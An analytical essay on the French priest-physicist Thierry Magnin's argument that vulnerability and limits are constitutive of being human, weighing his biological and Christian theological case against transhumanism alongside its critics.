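# Thierry Magnin on vulnerability and limits as part of being human

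## Magnin, transhumanism and the point in dispute

Thierry Magnin is a French physicist, theologian and Catholic priest who argues that transhumanism rests on a mistaken picture of human nature. Transhumanists believe it is possible and desirable to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, weak memory and death. Magnin replies that some of these limits are part of being human rather than defects. He thinks a person without openness to change, a limited life and dependence on other people would be less alive and less human.

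### Magnin and his texts

Magnin, born in 1953, was a professor and researcher in physics at the École des Mines in Saint-Étienne, an engineering school, according to the author's note to his *Taking care of the « strong and vulnerable » human being*. He holds doctorates in physics and theology and is a priest of the diocese of Saint-Étienne. He was rector of the Catholic University of Lyon in 2017, when his main texts on transhumanism appeared. The French bishops then elected him secretary general of their conference, starting 1 July 2019, as the Conférence des évêques de France announced in *Novembre 2018* (2018). He later served at the Catholic University of Lille as delegate rector for the humanities and student life. Université Catholique de Lille (2025) announced his retirement on 1 July 2025 and said he would continue his ministry as the diocese's delegate for Christian social thought.

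Magnin's fullest statement on the subject is a book of about 300 pages, *Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté* ("Thinking about the human in the age of the enhanced human"). Albin Michel published it in 2017 with a subtitle about facing the challenge of transhumanism, and Cassou-Mounat (2018) reviewed it for the journal *Projet*. Magnin restated its main points in two shorter pieces. The longer, *Prendre soin de l'humain « robuste et vulnérable » au temps des technosciences*, appeared in September 2017 in issue 47 of PLASTIR, a journal on plasticity in the sciences and the arts. He uses "technosciences" for research that joins knowing and making, such as synthetic biology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology. The other, *De la robustesse du cyborg à la vulnérabilité de l'humain*, dates from the same period and shares whole passages with the article. It contrasts the human being with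 the cyborg, a body part human and part machine.

Magnin had already written a book on the new biotechnologies in 2013. In 2017 he and the philosopher Mathieu Guillermin published an article on big data in biomedical research and personalised medicine, which is listed on UCLy's page *Mathieu Guillermin*. The religious studies catalogue RelBib lists other titles by him under *Magnin, Thierry 1953-*, including works on the human being "troubled" by vulnerability, the human measure in post- and transhumanism, and a Christian view of a civilisation of algorithms.

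### What transhumanists want

In *Visages du trans/posthumanisme a la lumiere de la question de l'humanisme*, the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (2015) defines transhumanism as encouraging individuals to improve their physical, cognitive and emotional capacities through material technologies, voluntarily and "indefinitely". The word "indefinitely" matters most for the dispute with Magnin, because it means that no level of health, memory or lifespan would complete the programme.

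The British biologist Julian Huxley launched the word "transhumanism" in 1957, in the opening essay of *New Bottles for New Wine*. He wanted a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In a 1951 lecture reprinted in the same volume, he had described a philosophy of "humanity attempting to overcome its limitations and to arrive at fuller fruition". Hottois thinks Huxley can be read modestly or boldly. Huxley complained that most people develop only a small part of their mental and spiritual powers, and the remedies he proposed were education, self-education and techniques of spiritual development, none of which requires an implant. But he also predicted an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human whose fossils were found in China in the 1920s, which suggests changes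 to bodies and genes. The World Transhumanist Association reproduced the decisive lines on its website, though its members, unlike Huxley, put technology at the centre.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, used a related word before Huxley's essay, writing in 1950 of humanity reaching "some Transhuman". Hottois distinguishes him from the transhumanists because, in Teilhard's scheme, technology carries evolution only so far and God must then take over. Still, Teilhard's example shows that the wish to go beyond the present human state also exists within Magnin's own Catholic tradition, and Magnin shares it. He closes the PLASTIR article with Pascal's line that man infinitely surpasses man, and calls this the true "augmentation". He and the transhumanists disagree about what this surpassing consists of and what it may leave behind.

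The Transhumanist Declaration, first drafted in 1998, is the movement's charter. Its signatories look forward to a humanity that has overcome ageing, the weaknesses of the mind, unwanted suffering and confinement to one planet, but they acknowledge that new technologies bring serious risks. In *Le transhumanisme, homme augmenté ou humanité diminuée*, Letendre outlines the movement's principles, placing the Declaration alongside individual autonomy and "morphological freedom", the freedom to reshape one's own body. Transhumanism's defenders thus see it largely as a doctrine of liberty, and they ask that people who want such changes be allowed to have them.

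*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, the report that Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited for the US National Science Foundation in 2002, has a different standing. It came from a government science agency, and its title refers to performance, not to death or a new species. The technologies are nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which French writers abbreviate to NBIC. A reviewer in the journal *Philosophiques* (*Comptes rendus*, 2017) defines transhumanism as an ideology that means to "improve" the human being by drawing on NBIC advances.

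The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman went much further in 2004 with *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. As the subtitle suggests, a reader who stays healthy with the means available now may survive until technology can hold off death altogether. Magnin cites this book for his statement that the quest for immortality is the ultimate aim of certain transhumanist currents.

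Magnin is right to say "certain" currents, because the movement has moderate and radical wings. The radicals hope for a posthuman, a being so altered or improved that it would no longer count as human in the present sense. The foreword to Besnier (2023), a booklet by a French philosopher on whom Magnin draws, lists the candidates: cyborgs filled with electronics, beings with a rewritten genome, or pure software with no body. Moderates may want only more healthy years and a better memory. Magnin does not always distinguish the two wings. Right after attributing the quest for immortality to certain currents, he writes that "transhumanist ideology" works to surpass the human species because its supporters find the species too imperfect. This fits the radicals well but is hard to square with Huxley's "man remaining man", and a moderate could fairly object that it does not describe their view.

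### Repair, enhancement and the "saved" human

Magnin is plainly pleased by medical progress and does not oppose technology. Both of his shorter texts open with several paragraphs on medical advances. He reports that doctors already use deep brain stimulation successfully against Parkinson's disease, though it carries risks, and he expects brain implants to help people with epilepsy. He also describes artificial hearts, cochlear implants for deaf people, and an artificial eye in which a camera and distance sensors feed a computer that sends the information to the brain through electrodes. He admires a vest, presented by the neuroscientist David Eagleman, that turns speech into vibrations on the skin so that people with hearing loss can learn to follow language by touch within weeks. In the cyborg paper he dwells on a twenty-year-old man who had lost all use of his arms and legs in a motorcycle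 accident. A medical team was fitting the man with electronic chips so that he could control artificial arms, which Magnin calls a sign of hope and a "return to life".

These are all repairs, because they restore a lost or missing function. Enhancement raises a healthy person's capacities above the usual range. Magnin's example is a device from the British company Cyborg Nest, modelled on the inner compass of some animals, that gives its wearer a sense of direction. The company invited customers to "design your evolution" and become cyborgs. Magnin expects this text to fascinate or worry many readers.

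The French surgeon Guy Vallancien draws the line between repair and enhancement. The publisher's summary of Vallancien (2017), *Homo artificialis*, opens with the formula: repair man, yes; enhance him, what for? Magnin is more permissive. He writes that the aim of increasing human capacities is old and "not necessarily negative". In the PLASTIR article he names improvements that "one can welcome": better sight and hearing, stronger immune defences, more memory, and a better sense of direction, which Cyborg Nest was selling. He sets conditions about risk and about how people take such changes into their lives, but he does not rule the changes out. This helps his case, because there is no sharp line between repair and enhancement. A vaccine, for example, gives a healthy child a defence the child never had, and few people would forbid it for that reason.

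Magnin criticises a shift in what people expect from technology. Hope for the repaired human, he writes, is giving way to the "much more troubling" vision of the enhanced human, in the wake of the American report of 2002, and some go on to imagine a human being whom technology has "saved". He deliberately moves from medicine to religion with the word "saved". He adds that some specialists in artificial intelligence dream of transferring the mind to a computer or robot and leaving behind the body, which they see as a cumbersome, ageing vehicle. The cochlear implant and the mind in the robot may draw on the same engineering, but people want them for different reasons, and Magnin objects to the wish to have no limits left.

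Magnin's image of a "slide" is open to doubt. In *Le transhumanisme*, the Catholic philosopher Philippe Capelle-Dumont (2017) rejects the language of continuity and argues that there is a "qualitative leap" between the enhanced human and the transhumanist project. Magnin's image is truer to how the technology develops, one useful device after another. But it requires him to explain, as a leap would not, at which step a welcome improvement becomes the abolition of a limit that people need.

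Maxime Derian, in an interview on the subject, points out that the English "enhancement" suggests improvement, whereas the French *augmenté* suggests an increase. In *L'homme augmenté existe déjà*, he therefore insists on defining the term before arguing about it. Magnin's translation of the title of the 2002 report shows why this is needed, since "improving" human performance becomes the "augmentation" of it. Much of his criticism is directed at the idea that more function makes a better human. A transhumanist may answer that enhancement, by definition, covers only changes for the better, but someone still has to say what "better" means, and Magnin suspects that his opponents measure it by performance alone.

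### The thesis in three claims

Magnin's argument depends on some limits being constitutive of being human, rather than just common among people. A feature is constitutive of a thing if the thing would no longer be the kind of thing it is without it. For instance, a melody has to unfold in time. It is still the same melody in another key, but if all its notes are played at once, it becomes a chord. Removing the time doesn't free the melody from a restriction, because the melody no longer exists. Magnin's own terms are "intrinsic property" and "essential characteristic", and "constitutive" describes what they have in common.

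He nowhere sets out his case as a numbered argument. Reconstructed from the two shorter texts, it comes to this:

1. *Living things are vulnerable by nature.* Magnin means that a living thing lets its surroundings change it, whether or not it is ill, while it also holds its structure together. In the cyborg paper he writes that "we postulate" this vulnerability as an intrinsic property of life, present in very different degrees from one living thing to another. A postulate is a starting point, and he offers findings from biology in its support.
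2. *Persons grow through limits and relationships.* A human being, for Magnin, is body, psyche and spirit together, and comes into the world having received everything and needing others in order to become someone. The Christian tradition, he writes, invites us to see human greatness even in weakness. He does not want people to remain in their weaknesses. He wants them to stop denying them, so that they can work on them as a possible place of growth.
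3. *A project to abolish limits therefore mistakes what a human is.* Transhumanists, on his reading, promise another world here below, without limitation and almost without chance events. He calls this a great illusion that denies the human being in its depth, and says of their "stainless cyborg" that it is less and less alive and less and less human.

A transhumanist can grant much of this and still reject the conclusion. Magnin finds vulnerability in biology in the sense of openness, the capacity to be changed. Ageing, dementia and death belong to vulnerability in the everyday sense of exposure to harm, which transhumanists hope to end. They don't object to change, and most of them want much more of it. Magnin concedes that openness and fragility are distinct when he writes that a "certain fragility" *can* come with the balance between robustness and vulnerability. If living things can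 never avoid that fragility, his conclusion is stronger, but if better medicine could reduce it without limit, a person might stay just as open without falling ill.

Magnin also has to show that something of value would be lost, because a radical transhumanist already believes that a being without limits would not be human. That is what "posthuman" means. His claim about what humans are therefore needs a claim about what is good for them. He thinks the human being of the transhumanists, "simplified" and programmed for high performance, would lose much of its creativity and of its capacity to contemplate and savour life, to recover from adversity and suffering, and to join with others in a common life.

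## The argument from biology: living things are both robust and vulnerable

Magnin's biological argument grew out of his interest in synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms with new or altered genomes. In *Vulnerability at the Heart of the Ethical Implications of New Biotechnologies*, Magnin (2015) began with a paradox about the robustness of engineered micro-organisms and concluded that vulnerability is a defining feature of all living beings. In 2017 he presented the argument again as a contrast between two professions.

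### The engineer and the biologist

Magnin describes an engineer of living things as someone who simplifies an organism to rebuild it, control it and use it at will. The engineer picks out certain functions, adds others, and tries to get as much output as possible from the "living machine". Magnin finds this reasonable when the organism is a bacterium, but he complains that the same state of mind has passed into "the head of the transhumanist", who sees people, too, only in terms of how well their biological functions perform. Biologists keep discovering how complex living things are, how much their surroundings affect the use of their genes, and how ecosystems modify them. Magnin writes that biology is giving up the view of an organism as a set of functions just as biotechnology risks confining itself to it.

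In practice the two professions overlap, and simplifying an organism is a good way to find out how complex it is. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut a bacterium's genome down to 473 genes, close to the fewest it needed to grow well in the laboratory. They did not know what 149 of those genes did. A team at Indiana University later showed that a version of this cell could still adapt. Over 2,000 generations of evolution, it regained the fitness it had lost when its genome was cut.

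Magnin borrows the phrase "simplified man" from the title of the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier's 2012 book, *L'homme simplifié*. Besnier uses it for what people already consent to become as they adjust to scientific theories and technical innovations, not for a future cyborg. He finds this "voluntary servitude" astonishing and calls for a revolt in which people claim their complexity and inner life as the sign of their freedom. In Magnin's summary, Besnier regards an exclusive concern with functional performance as a form of dehumanisation, and traces it to the idea of the human being as merely a "rational agent".

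Describing a person in simplified terms does not in itself reduce the person to those terms. A surgeon can treat the heart as a pump without thinking of the patient as a machine. The harm Besnier fears begins when people design devices and institutions around the simplified description and everyone else has to adapt to them. That can happen, but Magnin quotes no transhumanist who values functional performance alone. In the advertisement he does quote, Cyborg Nest, a company selling a sense of direction, told customers that sensing more would give them a better understanding and a deeper experience of life. A reader may doubt that a compass implant could do this, but the company was promising the richer experience that Magnin accuses transhumanists of neglecting.

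### Genes, neurons and experience

Magnin draws his evidence of complexity mainly from epigenetics and brain research. Epigenetics is the study of changes in how cells use their genes that don't alter the DNA sequence. A skin cell and a neuron carry the same DNA, but chemical marks on the DNA and on the proteins around it help keep different genes active in each. Some of these marks change with circumstances, and Magnin lists nutrition, exercise, stress management, pleasure and social life as possible influences in humans. He also quotes the scientist Joël de Rosnay, who was surprised that the body's functioning depends on how we live from day to day and not only on a "DNA programme".

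This is broadly right within one lifetime. Smoking, for example, leaves marks on the DNA of blood cells that researchers can still detect years after a person quits. The evidence on pleasure or friendship is harder to interpret, because when researchers find an unusual pattern of marks in lonely people, they cannot easily tell whether loneliness caused it.

Magnin then extends the claim to the next generation, writing that what human beings pass on to their offspring is partly the fruit of their behaviour. He needs to distinguish inheritance from direct exposure, such as the effect of a mother's diet or illness on a child in the womb, but he does not. People conceived during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 still had slightly different marks on a growth-related gene some sixty years later. They had been exposed as embryos to a famine their mothers did not choose. Because a girl's future egg cells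 are already in her body before birth, the same famine can also directly expose grandchildren.

A mark is inherited in the strict sense only if it passes through egg or sperm to descendants whom the original event never touched. Plants and some worms pass marks on this way for several generations. Mammals erase most of theirs twice in each generation, once in the cells that will become eggs and sperm and again soon after fertilisation. Some marks escape erasure, and some experiments on mice suggest that a father's diet or stress can affect his young. In humans, nobody has firmly separated such effects from those of shared genes, upbringing and habits. Parents' behaviour shapes what their children receive through food, language, money and example, but Magnin overstates what epigenetics has found. He could drop the claim without weakening his argument, which depends only on experience altering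 a living thing during its own life.

Research on the brain supports that point more securely. Neurons form and lose synapses, the junctions through which they pass signals, as a person learns, practises or recovers from an injury. The existing network shapes the person's experience, which in turn reshapes the network. Magnin adds that psychologists had long asserted that experience has this effect, but biologists have shown it only recently. In 2022 he published a book on neuroscience, *Foi et neurosciences* ("Faith and neuroscience"), which Gagnon (2024) reviewed in *Compte-rendu de Thierry Magnin, Foi et neurosciences. Dialogue sur l'homme vivant*. He was still working on the theme two years later, when he and Vincent Grégoire-Delory gave a talk on how the environment influences body, psyche and spirit, according to the programme in Université catholique de Lille's *Sciences, Technosciences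 and Faith* (2024).

Magnin goes beyond the neuroscience when he writes that "psychic and spiritual" experience reshapes the human brain. Prayer may well change the brain, as other repeated practices do, but this would not show that spirit is a third dimension alongside body and psyche. Magnin is careful to say only that respect for the unity of the three seems to him "signified and called for" by the links between biology and psyche, not that biologists have proved it. He is less careful when he calls the old dualism of the biological and the psychic "no longer tenable". Descartes, the best-known dualist, thought that mind and body constantly act on each other, so evidence that they do cannot refute him.

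### Plasticity as a balance

Magnin brings these findings together under the idea of plasticity, the capacity of a living thing to be reshaped while staying itself. He cites *Comment les pattes viennent au serpent* ("How legs come to the snake"), a 2004 essay by the philosopher of science Dominique Lambert and the biologist René Rezsöhazy. Lenartowicz (2005), in *Dominique Lambert, René Resöhazy. Comment les pattes viennent au serpent*, traced its ideas to "evo-devo", which compares how the embryos of different species develop, and to a French philosophical tradition that includes Henri Bergson and Teilhard de Chardin. A good example of constancy and change together in evo-devo is the homeobox, a stretch of DNA only 180 base pairs long that helps direct the growth of a body. Biologists have found strikingly similar homeoboxes in very different animals. With closely related sets of homeobox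 genes, a lizard embryo grows legs and a snake embryo does not.

Magnin also describes the individual organism as both robust and vulnerable. It is robust because its structure holds it together under disturbance, and vulnerable because what he calls "reception structures" let in outside influences. An organism that is too robust may lose its ability to adapt, while one that is too vulnerable may not survive. For example, a person could not learn a new name if experience never changed the brain's connections, and would soon forget it if every experience changed them freely.

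How much of biology the idea of plasticity can organise is still an open question. CORDIS's notice *Could plasticity become a main concept of theoretical and mathematical biology?* (2015) announced a lecture by Lambert on the subject. Université catholique de Lille's *Colloque Neurotech 2026* (2026) lists a talk by Rezsöhazy and the philosopher Antonine Nicoglou whose title makes a stronger claim, presenting plasticity as a necessary condition of life and its evolution. If that is true, an organism with no plasticity could not live, but it doesn't follow that one with less plasticity is less alive. A beetle, for example, learns far less than a crow but is just as alive.

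Magnin's conclusion depends on treating robustness as a matter of degree. In the PLASTIR article, his remark about the "stainless cyborg" immediately follows a warning against too much robustness. His argument, as reconstructed here, is that life needs openness as well as robustness, that transhumanists want as much robustness as possible, and that a being close to their ideal would therefore be nearly lifeless.

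A passage in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (Besnier, 2023) helps explain the word "stainless". Besnier recalls the philosopher Günther Anders, who described a modern distress at being unique and therefore bound to die. If we could turn ourselves into industrial products, we would be stainless and endlessly replaceable. Anders had talked with a dying man who wondered whether he could be preserved like canned fruit. Canned fruit neither rots nor ripens. If transhumanists wanted that kind of permanence, Magnin would be right about them.

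Many transhumanists want a body that withstands disease and a mind that goes on learning. Magnin presents robustness and openness as a balance, in which too much of one endangers the other, but organisms often become robust by being open. The immune system can fight off a virus because an earlier infection or a vaccine has changed it. Magnin himself welcomes stronger immune defences. He also conflates adaptation within one life with evolution across generations. A species whose members never died might evolve very slowly, yet each member could still learn and change.

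The French biologist Olivier Hamant uses the word "robustness" quite differently from Magnin. In slides for a talk, he attributes the robustness of living things to redundancy, variety, slowness and even inefficiency, and he contrasts it with performance. In his terms, a cyborg tuned for peak performance would be fragile, because it would have no reserves when conditions changed. This supports Magnin's distrust of performance as a measure of life, but it implies that the cyborg would not be robust enough, whereas Magnin finds it too robust.

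### From openness to harm

By the end of the PLASTIR article, Magnin uses "vulnerable" less to mean openness and more to mean exposure to harm. He writes there about weakness, disability and physical and mental decline, and describes the growth of "the vulnerable person" as the proper aim of technology. He connects the two meanings only in his remark about a "certain fragility", which he presents as a possible drawback of being both robust and vulnerable. The cyborg paper follows the article closely at this point but lacks that remark.

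Magnin does not develop the connection between openness and vulnerability, but some exposure to harm does come with openness. A brain that can learn from experience can also be injured by it, since the processes by which a person learns a language can also entrench a phobia, an addiction or the memory of an assault. It is hard to see how anyone could build a learner that only good experiences would change, because it would have to know beforehand which ones were good.

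Much of the harm that transhumanists hope to end takes openness away. Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses, and with them the capacity to learn. Ordinary ageing also makes the brain less plastic. Anyone who values openness therefore has a reason to want a cure in these cases.

*In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (Liedo and Rueda, 2021) distinguishes the vulnerability that all humans share from the vulnerability of particular people to particular harms because of their situation. Medicine can greatly reduce the second kind without eliminating the first. Someone who reached 150 with a perfect memory could still lose a friend or be hit by a bus. So a defence of human vulnerability in general does not establish which particular harms to leave in place.

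### The vibrating vest

The vest that turns speech into vibrations shows how much of the biology the two sides can share. At first the wearer feels only buzzing on the skin, but with practice the brain learns to connect patterns of vibration with words. Magnin says this takes a few weeks, citing a 2015 technology bulletin from the Fondation Télécom, which is weaker evidence than a trial. But the principle dates back to at least 1969, when Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that blind people could learn to recognise objects when a camera's signal drove a grid of vibrating points against their backs.

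The vest supports Magnin's position because it supplies only a signal, not a finished sense, so the wearer has to practise and let the device change her. This fits his description of human beings as "programmed to learn" and his demand that new technologies come with psychological support. But the wearer need not be deaf. David Eagleman, who presented the vest, has also proposed sending other information through it, including stock-market data, which would make it an enhancement.

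A transhumanist can therefore accept the biology and still ask for more plasticity. For example, she might want to reopen, in adults, the childhood periods in which the brain learns a language most easily. Magnin could answer that too much plasticity is dangerous, because an adult whose brain became as malleable as a baby's might lose the skills and memories that make her who she is. That would be a good reason to be careful about how much plasticity to add, and a sensible transhumanist would agree.

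### From a fact to a duty

Magnin moves from biology to ethics when he writes that respecting living things will "thus" mean, among other things, taking care of their vulnerability. But the fact that living things are vulnerable does not by itself establish this duty. Cell division is at least as essential to animals as plasticity, yet doctors try to stop it when it becomes cancer. Magnin also needs the premise that a living thing's defining traits are good for it, at least in the right measure. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle have long defended such premises, but with philosophical arguments, which discoveries about genes or neurons cannot replace.

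Facal (2024), in *Vulnerability Theory and Transhumanism*, derives a different duty from the vulnerability that all human beings share. He argues that this vulnerability matters morally and obliges us to reduce the harm that may come from it, a duty he calls the core ethical principle of transhumanism. This duty conflicts with Magnin's less than it seems to, because Magnin's biological argument is for protecting openness, while Facal is concerned with harm. A cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would satisfy both duties.

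Facal's and Magnin's principles conflict when a technology can prevent harm only by closing a person to experience. Suppose a soldier took a drug before a battle that stopped painful memories from forming. He might come home without nightmares but also without remorse. Under Facal's principle, preventing the nightmares counts in favour of the drug, though Facal could also count the loss of remorse as a harm. Magnin's principle counts against the drug, and many people who share none of his theology would also hesitate.

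Magnin's criterion for such cases is that a technology should respect and promote the unity and harmony of the bodily, the psychic and the spiritual, in their relations with their surroundings. The argument has also spread within the French Church. An English version of one of its bioethics sheets, in Christus Liberat's *Scientific and legal data*, contains the passage on robustness and vulnerability in almost the same words. The sheet suggests judging an intervention by whether it brings harmony or disharmony among the three dimensions, so as to favour "the power of being oneself", a phrase Magnin credits to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

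This gives a plausible answer about the soldier, who would be calm only because he had not taken in what he had done. It is less useful for a memory implant that works well and pleases its owner, because biologists have no measure of harmony between body and spirit. To judge that case, Magnin needs an account of what a person should become, and he finds one in Christian thought.

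## The argument from Christian thought: persons grow through weakness and relationship

Magnin's account of what a person should become starts from an old Christian view of the human being as body, psyche and spirit. The body is the living organism, and the psyche covers thought, emotion and learning. Spirit is harder to define, but Magnin seems to use the word for the inner life in which people reflect, make choices and open themselves to others and, if they believe, to God.

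### Body, psyche and spirit

The French bishops' bioethics sheet, which repeats Magnin's biological argument, gives the sources of this view. The English version from Christus Liberat quotes Paul's prayer that God will keep his readers whole in spirit, soul and body, and Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyon, for whom the perfect human being is the union of all three. It calls the spirit the "fine point of the soul", where God's Spirit speaks to a person. The French text, Diocèse de Lille's *Interactions biologie-psychisme* (2021), proposes an ethics with the vulnerable human being as its cornerstone.

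Magnin thinks biology calls for the threefold view because body and experience shape each other, so nobody can alter one part of a person without affecting the rest. He gives the example of astronauts, who need extensive psychological preparation as well as physical and technical training to cope with stress and the unexpected. Similarly, a student whose memory was stimulated before an exam would still need judgement to pass it. Like the findings on the brain, these examples support the unity of body and psyche but not a third dimension. A materialist could treat prayer and conscience as activities of the psyche. Magnin offers the threefold view only as a "backdrop" for the balanced use of technology.

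Irenaeus also supports Magnin less than the quotation suggests. In the same chapter, he says that people become perfect when their souls receive the Spirit of God, and that those who lack it remain incomplete. Magnin, by contrast, writes that everyone has all three dimensions. If the third is a gift from God, as Irenaeus thought, no discovery about neurons could be evidence for or against it.

### Zundel's "prefabricated" self

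Magnin takes his description of how a person develops from Maurice Zundel, a twentieth-century Swiss priest and writer. Zundel held that we come into the world with a "prefabricated" self, in which nothing yet comes from us. He wrote that we descend from plants and animals and carry the history of the universe and of our species in our unconscious.

Zundel saw a kind of poverty in having received everything. In Magnin's account, a newborn gradually discovers an inner life that no one else can enter, and a force that pushes her to take charge of her own life. She becomes autonomous, by which he means both unique and in relation with others, and she becomes creative when she gives in turn. Language illustrates this well, since a child gets all her words from other people but within a few years tells them things nobody has said before.

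Biology still matters in this account, because people always build themselves through what they have inherited. But Zundel thought that a person's true roots lie ahead of her, in what she is called to become. Magnin finds the same idea in François Cheng, a Chinese-born French writer from a different tradition.

Zundel lists the species' "will to last" among the things we inherit. Magnin does not develop this remark, but it suggests a reply to people who hope to live indefinitely. On Zundel's view, their wish belongs to the prefabricated self, so fulfilling it would not in itself make them more fully persons. The reply is limited, however, because a wish's origin does not settle whether it is good. Parents' love for their children also has an evolutionary history, and people generally don't value it less for that reason.

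Zundel's account works better against the dream of designing oneself from scratch. Even someone who could rewrite her own mind would have to choose the changes using knowledge and preferences she had largely received from others. But a transhumanist can agree with this and still want a cure for ageing. A woman of 200 could go on learning from her friends and giving to them, so it isn't obvious that receiving and giving require a failing body as well as other people.

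There is strong evidence that children need relationships to develop. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions to foster families or to the usual institutional care. Charles Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that, at four and a half, those assigned to foster care had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for the others. IQ is only a small part of what Zundel meant by becoming a person, but the trial shows that even abilities we think of as a child's own depend on the care she receives.

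### Pascal and the idol of omnipotence

Magnin's "true augmentation", the idea that man infinitely surpasses man, comes from the *Pensées* of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious thinker. Pascal argued that human beings are a paradox to themselves because they can neither reach certainty nor stop wanting it, and he told them to humble their proud reason and listen to God. Magnin uses the line more gently, saying that people who grow through their relationships discover that they are "crossed by infinity", which he sees as a source of freedom. Both men think people surpass themselves through something they receive and could not produce on their own.

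Pascal also explains how greatness can go with weakness without making weakness good. He wrote that man is great because he knows he is wretched, whereas a tree does not know it is wretched. Since the greatness lies in the knowledge, people have no reason to stay wretched. This is close to Magnin's demand that people stop denying their weaknesses.

Magnin contrasts this self-knowledge with what he calls the idol of omnipotence. An idol is a limited thing that people treat as if it were God, and Magnin is criticizing the belief that the technosciences can do anything. He describes the transhumanists' immortal "cyborg hero" as the image of a man "tired of his limits", and compares him with the old figure of the man of iron who controls everything. He notes that in science fiction a grain of sand usually jams the invulnerable machine. He thinks the idol is deeply rooted in the minds and upbringing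 of Westerners who live in a world of competition, so he does not blame transhumanists alone.

Magnin's idea of an idol fits people who want complete control over their lives, but not a researcher who wants to end dementia. The Transhumanist Declaration also acknowledges serious risks, which would be odd if its signatories worshipped omnipotence. Even when Magnin is right about someone's motives, he has not shown that what they want is bad, since a vain inventor can still produce an excellent drug. The idea is more useful to people examining their own wishes, such as someone deciding whether another improvement would help her live or only postpone her discontent.

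### Non-separability and creation by relationships

Magnin also looks for the importance of relationship in physics, arguing in *Non-separability, complexity and Creation by relationships* that quantum physicists and theologians both meet a limit to what they can know, and both find relations where one might expect independent things.

Two particles are non-separable, or entangled, when they share a single state and neither has a complete state of its own. Koperski, in *Quantum Mechanics and Theology*, describes two entangled photons travelling in opposite directions. An experimenter who tests one with a polarising filter gets vertical or horizontal at random, each half the time. But whenever experimenters test both photons with the same kind of filter, the results match.

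Entangled particles differ from a pair of gloves in separate boxes. Anyone who finds the left glove knows at once that the other is the right one, and each glove was left or right all along. Physicists have shown that entangled particles cannot all have their results fixed in advance in this way if nothing done to one affects the other. On the standard interpretation, entangled photons have no definite polarisation until someone measures them. No one can use the link to send a message.

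Magnin relates this to the Christian doctrine of the Trinity, in which one God exists as three persons, Father, Son and Holy Spirit. He follows Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century cardinal and philosopher who traced the world's unity to the communion of these three persons. In this "creation by relationships", love among the divine persons overflows and gives existence to everything else at every moment. Creatures depend on God but remain distinct from him. Magnin says that the more fully human a person becomes, the more God appears both close to her and completely other. People break this relationship when they take God's place or build idols. Magnin also contrasts God's full power with the powerlessness of Christ on the cross, which suggests that the idol of omnipotence also gives a false picture of God.

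The weaker half of Magnin's comparison between physics and theology is the claim that both face a limit of knowledge. Magnin says that physicists can predict what they will observe but cannot describe reality directly, just as theologians cannot capture God in words. He borrows the philosopher Gabriel Marcel's distinction between a problem, which lies in front of the person asking, and a mystery, in which that person is involved. But Koperski points out that, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle has no exact position and momentum at the same time, so the physicist is not ignorant of some hidden fact. Theologians, by contrast, usually believe that there is more truth about God than anyone can grasp.

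Magnin presents this explicitly as an analogy. It concerns the logic with which physicists and theologians represent their subjects, "not the attributes" of particles or of Christ. He takes this logic, the "included middle", from the physicist Basarab Nicolescu. Under this logic, two things that exclude each other at one level of reality may be united at another. Magnin applies it to wave and particle, and then to the finite and the infinite in Christ. He belonged to Nicolescu's circle, which promotes transdisciplinarity, an approach to questions that cross disciplinary boundaries. He also sat on the editorial board of *Transdisciplinarity in Science and Religion* (2009), which Nicolescu directed.

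Other writers use such comparisons cautiously. The theologian Simmons calls his own use of entanglement "metaphorical". Koperski worries that appealing to quantum mysteries may simply let theologians live with a contradiction. He also notes that measurement breaks entanglement, but nobody who compares entanglement with God's presence in the world thinks that this presence collapses from time to time.

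The analogy proves nothing about persons, since entangled photons don't trust or need each other. Magnin does not discuss transhumanism in this article. The analogy can, however, answer a critic of Zundel who insists that in nature separate things always come first and relations second, because quantum physics, on the standard interpretation, provides an exception. Finding out whether persons are another exception requires studying persons, so the Romanian orphans are much better evidence than photons.

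### Weakness as a place of growth

Magnin's appeal to weakness depends on the "witness" of disabled people. He describes men and women who "radiate" humanity and have found more life, intelligence and love from within their weakness, often while using the most advanced technology. He says they have overcome barriers created by society's view of them and by their own view of themselves. In the cyborg paper, he calls this a "provocative and beautiful invitation" to everyone, ill or well.

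Many disabled people distrust this kind of praise. Stella Young, an Australian comedian and journalist who used a wheelchair, attacked it in a 2014 talk as "inspiration porn", which turns disabled people into objects for the benefit of everyone else. She said that smiling at a flight of stairs had never turned it into a ramp. Magnin comes uncomfortably close to what she describes. In this passage he names no one, quotes no disabled person, and makes disabled people's lives a lesson for others. He does see that society built the barricades, but he praises disabled people for getting past them when they might prefer society to remove them.

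Magnin's demand that people work on their weaknesses rather than remain in them is a better answer to the charge that he makes suffering look good. In *La vulnérabilité au prisme du monde technologique*, a review of essays on vulnerability and technology, Champagne (2020) reports a distinction between accidental vulnerability, which people should act to prevent, and the vulnerability that belongs to life itself, for which they have to find a meaning. This distinction helps Magnin's case and resembles Liedo and Rueda's. Champagne adds that the contributors never present vulnerability as a means of salvation.

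This answer weakens Magnin's case, however. If working on a weakness can include removing it, as when surgeons give a paralysed man control of artificial arms, then the chance of growth is no reason to keep the weakness. Growth is instead something to hope for when a cure is unavailable or incomplete, and a transhumanist can hope for it too.

For *The disability paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to think such lives undesirable. The interviewees' explanations are very close to Magnin's view. They said that their quality of life, whether good or poor, depended on a balance of body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with the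 people around them. But nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their quality of life good, and interviews cannot establish whether disability helped the others to grow or they lived well in spite of it.

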